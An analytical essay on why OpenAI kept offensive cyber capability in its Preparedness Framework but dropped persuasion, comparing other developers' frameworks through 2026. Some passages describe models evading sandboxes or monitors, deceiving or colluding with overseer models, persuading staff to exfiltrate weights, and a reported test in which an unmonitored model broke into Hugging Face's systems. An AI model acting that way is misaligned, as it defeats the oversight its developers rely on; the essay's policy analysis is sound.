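# Why offensive cyber stayed in AI developers' safety frameworks and persuasion did not

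## Safety frameworks and the two domains in 2023

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer lists the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and commits to certain actions if a model has them. OpenAI published its first, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The list included offensive cyber capability, meaning a model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses or carry out attacks on computer systems, and persuasion, meaning its ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI put both under the same rules, but in April 2025 it kept offensive cyber capability in the framework and removed persuasion.

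### How a safety framework works

The early frameworks use different terms but follow much the same procedure. Each starts with a capability and a threat model, which is an account of how someone could use that capability to do great harm. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) lists what a threat model needs to cover, including who might attempt an attack and why, the kind of attack, its methods and targets, and how likely and how bad the result would be.

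The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes a level of ability that obliges the developer to act. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, does this. Its researchers trace the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then identify the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in that harm. For example, one of the cyber entries in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 addresses attacks that disrupt critical national infrastructure. Such attacks had required a lot of expertise at every stage, which amateurs lacked, so Google DeepMind set the threshold at the point where a model could enable an amateur to carry one out.

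A model can pass a threshold during training, so developers have to repeat their tests. Anthropic committed to testing every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Both companies designed their tests to give a warning somewhat below the real threshold, to leave time for a response. Testers also have to draw out the most a model can do, since someone who stole the model or a determined user would try to do the same. For misuse risks, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools available without it. Anthropic suggested measuring uplift with an experiment comparing a group of people who have the model to a similar group who do not.

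Finally, if the results show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Others limit what users can do with the model after release, through refusals, filters and monitoring. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back. Anthropic promised to pause training in that case. Google DeepMind's commitment was more flexible. It would either put development or deployment on hold or add further measures, such as more precise tests.

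METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that they were voluntary at first. Even so, the list of capabilities in a framework matters a good deal, because a capability on it can stop a release. Other capabilities may get plenty of attention elsewhere in the company, but the framework doesn't require anyone to delay a release over their test results.

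### OpenAI's beta framework

OpenAI included persuasion early in its plans for tracking frontier risks. In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI (2023) announced on 26 October 2023 that it planned to track cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) listed essentially the same four areas for a US Senate forum on 6 December, with "individualized persuasion" first.

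OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It had four categories:

- cybersecurity;
- CBRN, that is, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- persuasion;
- model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and do AI research without people.

OpenAI described these as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It expected the list to grow and set up a separate line of work to look for risks nobody had yet thought of. Staff who proposed changing the framework had to present the evidence both for and against the change.

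OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm "many individuals", including through human extinction. It first quantified "many" in 2025, when the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* specified thousands.

Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The Preparedness team was to score every model twice in each category, once without safeguards and once with them. For the first score, it would use the most dangerous version it could make, including versions trained further for the misuse in question. Based on the second score, OpenAI could release only models rated medium or below and continue developing only models rated high or below. These limits applied to every category, so a high score in one of the four was enough to block release. However, OpenAI counted restricting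 a model to trusted parties as a possible safeguard, so a model too risky for general release might still qualify for limited release.

On paper, the rule restricted models for persuasion just as it did for cybersecurity. OpenAI illustrated it with two invented scenarios, one for each domain. In the first, the team finds that a newly trained model scores high in persuasion, and an internal Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. The company then cannot release the model until safeguards lower the score to medium, and it must protect the model from thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. Leadership approves the plan, further tests and an outside audit confirm the lower score, and the company releases the model. In the second scenario, the team forecasts that a model still in training will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops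 training until safeguards can hold the score at high.

### The cyber and persuasion levels side by side

The two scales shared their four labels and little else.

| Level | Cybersecurity | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps with attacks only outside programming, for instance by translating or by condensing confidential material | Produces content about as persuasive as a low-quality article |
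| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive (OpenAI's example is more than a twofold saving of time) at key tasks, such as turning a known exploit into an attack | Matches typical human content: an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly assigned person |
| High | Finds and develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | Matches a "country-wide change agent" |
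| Critical | Finds and develops working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not know of) of every severity in all software, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Can convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest |

OpenAI based its cyber risk levels on operational tasks. A model either produces a working exploit for a given target or fails to. Even the medium level is based on how much time the model saves a human attacker on a named task. OpenAI's reasons for these thresholds were also operational. Exploits that take over an iPhone without any action by its owner are scarce, and a model that could make them would remove a bottleneck for attackers of many skill levels.

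OpenAI based its persuasion levels on kinds of human persuader. It defined a model's persuasive capability as the level of human persuasive content that the model could turn into a commodity. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a great deal of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast, whereas a model could generate everything up to its own level at almost no cost. Even the medium level worried OpenAI because a model that argued no better than an ordinary person would still give its user the equivalent of a "large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" for scams, marketing or politics.

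The argument about cost seems sound, but the comparison to a country-wide change agent is weaker. OpenAI did not describe or name such a person, so it is unclear whether it meant a party leader, a preacher or a television host. Such people also owe much of their influence to an office, a reputation or an existing audience, which a model that produces text does not start with. OpenAI required the model to be "empirically comparable" to such a person, which implies a measurement, but there was no agreed measure of the person's persuasiveness.

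The cyber scale was imprecise. OpenAI did not define "hardened", and the first route to critical, read literally, requires exploits for every software project in existence. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a generally favourable commentary on the beta, objected that the document was very vague in several places and that the critical thresholds seemed too high. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) quoted Mądry as saying on the day of the launch, "We really need to have science," and OpenAI conceded in the framework that all its thresholds from medium upwards were still speculative.

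The two domains also differed in the harms OpenAI described. For critical cyber capability it cited the hacking of military and industrial systems, which could easily lead to mass death or enormous economic damage. For high persuasion it cited elections and "democratic outcomes", and for critical persuasion the control of nation-states, the extraction of secrets and interference with democracy. These are grave harms, but OpenAI defined catastrophe in terms of deaths, severe harm to individuals and economic damage. A manipulated election would need at least one more step to cause any of those, and OpenAI did not say what that step was. Persuasion therefore fitted the framework's own definition less well than cyber did from the beginning.

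### What else the persuasion category held

The persuasion category in the beta also included OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering. Social engineering, the hacker's term for tricking people into giving up passwords or access, could as easily have gone under cybersecurity. Two months earlier, in October, OpenAI had used the heading of cyber capabilities to report its trials of whether GPT-4 could help with phishing. The testers had found that the model struggled to identify targets but drafted realistic messages once it had background on a person. OpenAI acknowledged that the boundary between the categories was partly a matter of convenience when it attributed the grouping of some risks to "operational efficiencies".

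The sample scorecard in the beta, with placeholders instead of results, gives an idea of how much the category took in. Some of the proposed tests concerned public opinion:

- whether articles by the model shifted people's political beliefs more than articles by humans;
- whether a long-running "digital friend" did so when the friend was a model and not a person;
- whether the model's appeals raised more money for a charity.

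Others were about security. OpenAI proposed to check whether the model could persuade employees to hand over their login details, run code with a hidden backdoor, or copy the model's weights to a new location. One item would monitor use of the model rather than test it, by counting how many users employed it for political persuasion and searching for election campaigns that relied on it.

By comparison, the sample cyber tests all measured technical skill, either in the model or in people using it. They included multiple-choice questions drawn from reports of professional break-in tests, a search for faults in misconfigured web servers, and a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

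In this made-up scorecard, persuasion was rated medium before safeguards and low after them, while cybersecurity was rated low both times. The scores were only illustrative, but they suggest that OpenAI readily imagined persuasion as the more advanced of the two. It is harder to see how persuasion would fall to low, since safeguards would have to make the model's political writing no more convincing than a low-quality article. OpenAI listed general safeguards, such as refusals, restricted access and the removal of training data, but did not explain which of them would have that effect.

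### The first lists of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published its policy before OpenAI. The policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and named two sources of catastrophic risk: deliberate misuse, with CBRN and cyber threats as the examples, and models that act and replicate on their own. It did not mention persuasion under either. Anthropic defined catastrophe by nearly the same magnitudes as OpenAI, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but added that the AI model must cause the damage directly. It assigned misinformation to its other safety work. Mass persuasion works through what a footnote called "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which Anthropic considered important but out of scope.

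Anthropic also said it had focused on the sources of catastrophe that it thought would probably come first and that it believed it could test for with "reasonable assessments". Anthropic had therefore made testability an explicit criterion for choosing risks before OpenAI published its framework.

Cyber had a firm place in that first policy but received little attention. Anthropic focused initially on biological weapons and expected to work with experts on cyber threat models later. The policy set a single threshold for all kinds of misuse, which a model would meet if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that Anthropic and other companies separate "biological misuse" from "cyber misuse" and set a threshold for each.

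Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, because the company's initial research suggested that future models were most likely to pose severe risks in these domains. It set two cybersecurity thresholds, one for a model that could enable amateurs to attack critical infrastructure and one for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. The company also named candidates for later versions, including misaligned AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, but not persuasion.

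Three months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three frameworks and named four threats: biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. Of the three developers, only OpenAI had included a category for persuasion in its first framework, and it removed that category in 2025.

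## What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The new version replaced the beta's four categories with three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must test these capabilities in every covered release and prepare safeguards for them. OpenAI also introduced a lighter status, the Research Category, for capabilities that it studies as possible sources of severe harm but does not yet track. It did not give persuasion either status.

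For each frontier model it releases, OpenAI runs automated tests in every Tracked Category and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the model has reached High, OpenAI cannot release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has not required any of this for persuasion.

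### The five criteria

OpenAI describes its choice of categories as a holistic assessment that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI in this area to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
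3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model in the area would produce severe harm.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. An outcome can count as new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of actor behind it.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

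OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It set this threshold high on purpose, saying that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms and that it wanted the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* informed the criteria "in part", but doesn't say which part. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable to Meta, which he had attacked for it at the time. This requirement is the least intuitive of the five, since a slow disaster can kill as many people as a fast one. The likely rationale is that a company can respond to a slow and reversible harm after it appears, but has to prepare beforehand for one that is instantaneous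 or irremediable. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, supports this reading because it presents the criteria as a way to identify the risks to prepare for in advance.

### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI kept cybersecurity in its framework and reworded both of the category's thresholds. In 2023, a model could reach High by, for instance, developing exploits against hardened targets without human help. Under the 2025 wording, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do that by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. The emphasis has moved towards volume, and OpenAI worries that automation at this level would multiply existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

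To reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, a model previously had to develop zero-day exploits in all software. It now has to develop them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The alternative criterion, devising and executing new attack strategies given only a high-level goal, stayed nearly the same.

Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had reworded the cyber thresholds but left them essentially unchanged. That seems right for the High threshold. The Critical threshold changed more, because its old wording, taken literally, was almost impossible to meet. OpenAI did not make the same correction in its description of the associated risk, which still refers to exploits "for all software".

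Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds version 2 more sensibly structured than the beta but expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones. Cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category in which OpenAI must have safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High. OpenAI reasons that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods might get past its sandbox or its monitors, and that OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and mitigate every other risk in the framework. This is a reason to keep cyber on the list regardless of what criminals or foreign governments might do with the model.

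OpenAI kept two parts of the old persuasion category, social engineering and deception, under other headings. Social engineering went into Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category for models that can carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The definition includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Deception went into another Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, which also covers sabotage and a model's collusion with the models meant to oversee it.

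In both places, the model deceives a target to make some further harm possible. The target might be an employee with a password, or a monitor that would otherwise raise an alarm. A model that talks thousands of voters or savers into something for a paying client falls under neither heading. OpenAI in effect stopped treating persuasion as a danger in its own right and kept it only as a means of hacking or escaping control.

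### OpenAI's stated reason

OpenAI explained the removal in one paragraph of the framework. It said that other parts of its safety work already dealt with persuasion and that many of the challenges required solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also said that the framework was for risks that met a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

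OpenAI named three places where it would handle persuasion instead:

- the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave;
- its restrictions on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying;
- its investigations into misuse, including the detection and disruption of influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

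The Model Spec governs what a model will write, the restrictions govern what customers may do with it, and the investigations identify people already misusing it. None of these requires OpenAI to find out how persuasive a new model is before releasing it. OpenAI promised to keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on users' emotional well-being, but it did not set a threshold for this research or commit to acting on the results.

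The argument about society is the weakest part of the explanation. To show its contribution, OpenAI cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition that sets a technical standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state bills on content provenance in Florida and California. Provenance records help people recognise a faked video, but they do little about a chatbot that argues very well and that everyone knows is a chatbot.

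OpenAI also calls for public action in domains that it still tracks. Its guidelines for a model with High cyber capability include contributing to better cyberdefence policies, and those for Critical biological capability include contributing to pandemic preparedness. Since biology and cyber stayed in the framework even though they too need a societal response, that need does not explain why OpenAI removed persuasion.

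### The criteria applied to both domains

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. The paragraph hints at severity, because it refers to the definition of severe harm just before it mentions the criteria. Anything more specific is analysis and should not be taken for OpenAI's own view. On that understanding, the two domains compare roughly like this:

| Criterion | Offensive cyber capability | Persuasion |
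|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Met | Arguable |
| Measurable | Largely met | Weakly met |
| Severe | Met in the worst cases | Doubtful |
| Net new | Met | Met |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Met in the worst cases | Usually not met |

Offensive cyber and persuasion differ little on novelty. Governments could attack computer networks and spread propaganda well before 2021, so neither activity is new in kind. But OpenAI also accepts novelty of scale, cost or actor, so an amateur suddenly able to do what used to take a trained team would count. Persuasion meets the novelty test for the same reason. OpenAI had made this case in the beta, when it compared a moderately persuasive model to a large and very cheap workforce.

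The plausibility and severity criteria are harder for persuasion to meet. A cyber capability can lead to severe harm in a few steps: a model finds a flaw in a power grid's control system, an attacker uses it, and hospitals lose power. Persuasion could also cause severe harm if propaganda incited mass killing, false medical claims kept much of a population from treatment during an epidemic, or enough fraud added up to hundreds of billions of dollars. But these harms require a great many people to act on what they read while officials, relatives and rival campaigners tell them something else. It would also be difficult to tell how much a model's skill had contributed. Election interference, the harm that OpenAI emphasised most in 2023, is even less directly connected to deaths or losses on the required scale.

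This argument would also count against AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks even though its path to harm is long and uncertain. OpenAI justified that category by citing the risk of a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities "which could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", without identifying any particular death or loss. OpenAI could reasonably answer that faster AI research threatens its control over every other risk, much as hacking does, but that is not one of the five criteria. If persuasion failed the criteria because its harms are indirect, OpenAI held it to a stricter standard than self-improvement.

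To treat a risk as measurable, OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A tester can check whether an exploit works. An experimenter can also measure how far a conversation moves people's stated opinions, but a shift of several points on a questionnaire is weak evidence that a model could help cause a massacre or a collapse in vaccination.

Whether persuasion meets the last criterion depends on which outcome counts as the harm. OpenAI's wording concerns the harm "once realized", so the speed of the campaign that led to it does not matter. If the outcome is a massacre, the victims suffer at once, even if the incitement took a year. If it is a false belief or a bad election result, there is time for counter-arguments, lawsuits and another election, and persuasion fails the criterion. Cyber harms vary too. An attack on a hospital's systems can kill patients within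 hours, while a company that has lost its files to ransomware can often restore them from backups. OpenAI evidently judged cyber by its worst cases, and persuasion might narrowly meet the criterion if judged the same way.

Persuasion does worse than cyber on four criteria and about as well on one, so OpenAI had some basis in its own rules for treating them differently. Severity was probably the decisive criterion. Mowshowitz, by contrast, could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. That requirement may well have played a part, but in its explanation OpenAI cited the definition of severe harm and did not mention speed or remedies.

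### The comparison with nuclear risk

Persuasion's failure to qualify as a Tracked Category does not explain why OpenAI did not make it a Research Category. OpenAI did make nuclear and radiological threats a Research Category in April 2025, having grouped them with biological and chemical threats in the beta. Its reasons were that the expertise for building a working weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

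So OpenAI kept a capability on its list even though it could not test that capability properly and there were large physical obstacles between the model and the harm. It treated two kinds of autonomy in the same way. OpenAI said that the threat models for Long-range Autonomy and for Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources) were not yet mature enough for a Tracked Category but justified further research.

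OpenAI uses Research Categories for capabilities that need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously, and for capabilities that could weaken its other safeguards. It makes only light commitments for these categories, promising to develop the threat models, improve measurement and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It also reviews each category periodically and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend a change to the framework. Persuasion would have fitted well here if its only problems had been that it was hard to measure or that its threat model was immature, so difficulty of measurement cannot be the whole reason OpenAI removed it.

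It is less clear why OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category. A Research Category must have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm, so OpenAI may have concluded that persuasion lacks that potential. That would be a sharp change of mind, because sixteen months earlier it had defined a critical level for persuasion and described a model at that level as a threat to nation-states. OpenAI said that a year of research and deployment had given it greater clarity about which risks to prioritise, but it cited no finding about persuasion. Alternatively, it may have had a reason outside its criteria, such as a preference for dealing with political speech through usage rules.

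The comparison is limited because nuclear risk might have been included for either of two reasons. A nuclear weapon would clearly meet the severity criterion, and the US government is an obvious partner with the classified knowledge that OpenAI lacks.

### The critics of the removal

Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed criticism. He had thought persuasion was one of the first framework's best features, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He accepted that society has to provide much of the response to persuasive AI, and that some work on lesser persuasion risks belongs elsewhere in OpenAI. But he did not think society could cope with a model at the old critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. He thought OpenAI should not pass on the responsibility even for a model at the level of a "country-wide change agent".

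In OpenAI's defence, it had claimed only that many of the challenges require societal solutions, and the old critical level for persuasion describes an ability that no human persuader is known to have and that may be unattainable. But that uncertainty is also a reason to keep monitoring persuasion, since a preparedness framework, as Mowshowitz says, is meant to track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI can restore persuasion at any time, because it reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant. However, a company that has stopped requiring the tests is less likely to learn it in time, so I find the objection to removing persuasion stronger than the reply that OpenAI can restore it.

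Mowshowitz concedes that there is good reason to leave a harm out of the framework if society can deal with it after it has begun. He doubts that this holds for strong persuasion, because the people who would have to undo the damage might no longer want to. A sufficiently persuasive model could also convince its users that it was not especially persuasive. He believes the problem starts well below the old critical level.

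One reply is that persuasion seldom reaches everybody. Opponents, journalists and foreign governments remain unconvinced and can organise a response, and may have persuasive models of their own. This reply seems sufficient for a public propaganda campaign, but it is less convincing for a chatbot that talks privately with much of the population, because no opponent takes part in those conversations.

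Mowshowitz also objects to the whole method of listing specific, measurable threats, which he regards as defending only against moves one can describe in advance. He notes that OpenAI dropped its separate treatment of unknown risks in the same revision. OpenAI's best defence is that a rule with the power to stop a release needs a trigger that staff can recognise. That justifies strict conditions for a Tracked Category, but hardly for a Research Category, which stops nothing. (Mowshowitz also asked OpenAI's o3 model for an assessment, and it recommended restoring persuasion at least to that status. This is a nice detail, though a chatbot's verdict on its maker is not worth much as evidence.)

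Goldman and Kahn (2025) gathered reactions for Fortune the day after the release, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, mostly described the change, while others were more critical. Krishna thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or for its own usage rules, and he called the persuasive capabilities of AI in politics "still a contested issue".

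Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutes, said that the decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. But the framework is about harm to thousands of people at a time, and OpenAI can protect vulnerable users in other ways, as it has since done to some extent. In August 2026, for example, it updated the Model Spec to clarify how models should conduct relational interactions with teenagers (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Her point about authoritarian states is harder to answer this way, because a government that controls the media can direct persuasion at a whole population and suppress the replies.

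Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues", but offered no evidence for this in the remarks Fortune printed. He was only partly right about deception, because OpenAI placed it under Undermining Safeguards. Persuasive power is also not harmful in itself. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

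Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. But OpenAI kept cybersecurity and biology, where it also expected rapid progress, and wrote that its models would soon be able to create meaningful risks of severe harm. This suggests that it was not retreating from growing risks in general. Bogen's concern applies better to persuasion alone, and OpenAI could have addressed it by publishing the assessment behind the removal.

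The only person in the article who defended the change was a safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. I think he identified the real differences between the domains. They are a good argument against treating persuasion as a Tracked Category, but the nuclear example shows that OpenAI was willing to keep studying a risk it could not evaluate well.

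### The rules on political persuasion since the removal

With persuasion outside the framework, OpenAI's main written rule on it is in the *Model Spec* (2025). The edition of 27 October 2025 says that models must not produce advice, instructions or content specifically designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups. The rule has "root" status, so neither developers nor users can override it. OpenAI's examples of forbidden requests include a campaign advertisement that plays on young Americans' fears of the Chinese Communist Party and a letter meant to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans.

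OpenAI allows political persuasion aimed at a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic or party, provided it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular group. A model should agree to write a persuasive speech for a named candidate. In one worked example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer relevant information and the general case for the other side, but no arguments tailored to him. If it tailored its arguments, anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

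In the "red lines" at the start of the document, OpenAI makes a broader commitment not to allow the use of its models for targeted or scaled manipulation, or for eroding participation in civic processes. It also notes that its usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including generating political messages at scale.

A request for a candidate's speech usually doesn't show whether it comes from a student or a campaign manager. Under these rules, the model should write the speech for either, although the campaign manager is breaking the usage policies. OpenAI has to catch that violation by monitoring accounts. It says much the same about spam and scams, which are hard to prevent through model behaviour because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards.

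The Model Spec's rule also restricts how a message is targeted, whereas the levels in the beta concerned how persuasive it was. A speech to the general public would comply however persuasive it was. The rule also covers only politics, while the old critical level covered any belief that went against a person's interest. OpenAI justifies its caution by saying that its models' persuasive capabilities are advancing, which is odd given its decision to stop tracking them. It adds that it is looking for ways to let models engage with more political content, and that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

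OpenAI has since revised the document, with an August 2026 update that covered teenagers, false premises in users' questions and the limits of a model's abilities. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the text around five values. One is human agency, which CNA reported as meaning that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the main changes in that edition, and none concerns political manipulation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, in which Mowshowitz compares the new text with the old, finds the red lines unchanged. It points to a new example in which a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both sides' views and not quietly slant its answer to please the user. The rule against targeted political manipulation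 therefore appears to stand, with some added protection against one-sided answers.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI still relied on version 2 well into 2026. In a separate governance document published that May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, the day of the Model Spec update about teenagers, it announced that it was rewriting the framework.

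OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite had to do with hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. During a test, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. In version 2, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite only after concluding that Astra might already have done so.

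The measures that came with the announcement were about controlling capable models, and none of them covered persuasion. OpenAI introduced monitoring that samples every token a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which uses roughly 20 per cent more computing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that the company was building in alignment and security safeguards earlier, applying tougher ones as it scaled up the later stages of training, and devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act.

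OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by mid-November 2026. Its *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, which include the revised Model Spec, several documents on particular models and a report on disrupting "false front" operations. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company now reviews a model before each stage, from sandboxed training to internal use to public release. OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

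## What other developers and lawmakers did

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, the framework became more like those of its competitors. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had never listed persuasion, and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Between September 2025 and May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI itself each added the risk to a framework under a new name, harmful manipulation, which means the distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. Only Google DeepMind set a threshold for it.

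### The frameworks compared

METR counted twelve developers with published safety frameworks in 2025. Some developers have since written a second document to satisfy new laws in Europe and California. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets those laws. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law. Microsoft revised its February 2025 *Frontier Governance Framework* a year later to take account of the new laws.

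| Framework | Cyber listed? | Cyber threshold | Manipulation listed? | Manipulation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Yes | High and Critical | No | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | Three tiers | Yes | None |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | Tiered system | No | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | One level | Yes | One level, "exploratory" |
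| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2026) | Yes | Four levels; High and Critical require further review and safeguards | Yes | None yet; research under way |

All five documents cover cyber and grade it by capability. Three cover manipulation, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has described a level of manipulative ability at which it must act. The comparison covers only four of twelve developers, though these include the three that wrote the first frameworks.

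A threshold can disrupt the work of the company that sets it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did once it suspected that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI extended its monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluation, to every use of Astra with tools. It also required its strictest security for all work on the model, and many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to better-protected systems.

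OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two months later, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The break-in at Hugging Face had also pushed OpenAI towards tighter controls, but the company tied the extra measures for Astra to the cyber threshold. It has no manipulation threshold that could trigger similar measures.

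### Anthropic's treatment of cyber

Anthropic fits the pattern less closely than the table suggests. Its first policy named cyber threats but had one threshold for all kinds of misuse. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic set separate thresholds for CBRN weapons and for automated AI research. It listed cyber operations as a capability that needed further investigation, but set no threshold for it. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but thought the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

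For a time, Anthropic treated cyber much as OpenAI now treats its Research Categories. A developer could therefore regard cyber as a serious risk and keep it in its framework before deciding what level of ability should require it to act.

Anthropic has since substantially updated the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes version 3.0 of 24 February 2026, which Anthropic revised four times by July. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and published risk reports.

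The cyber tiers in the table come from Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which covers how the company assesses and mitigates risks from cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, but does not list manipulation. Anthropic uses a tiered system to evaluate models against these four groups of risk.

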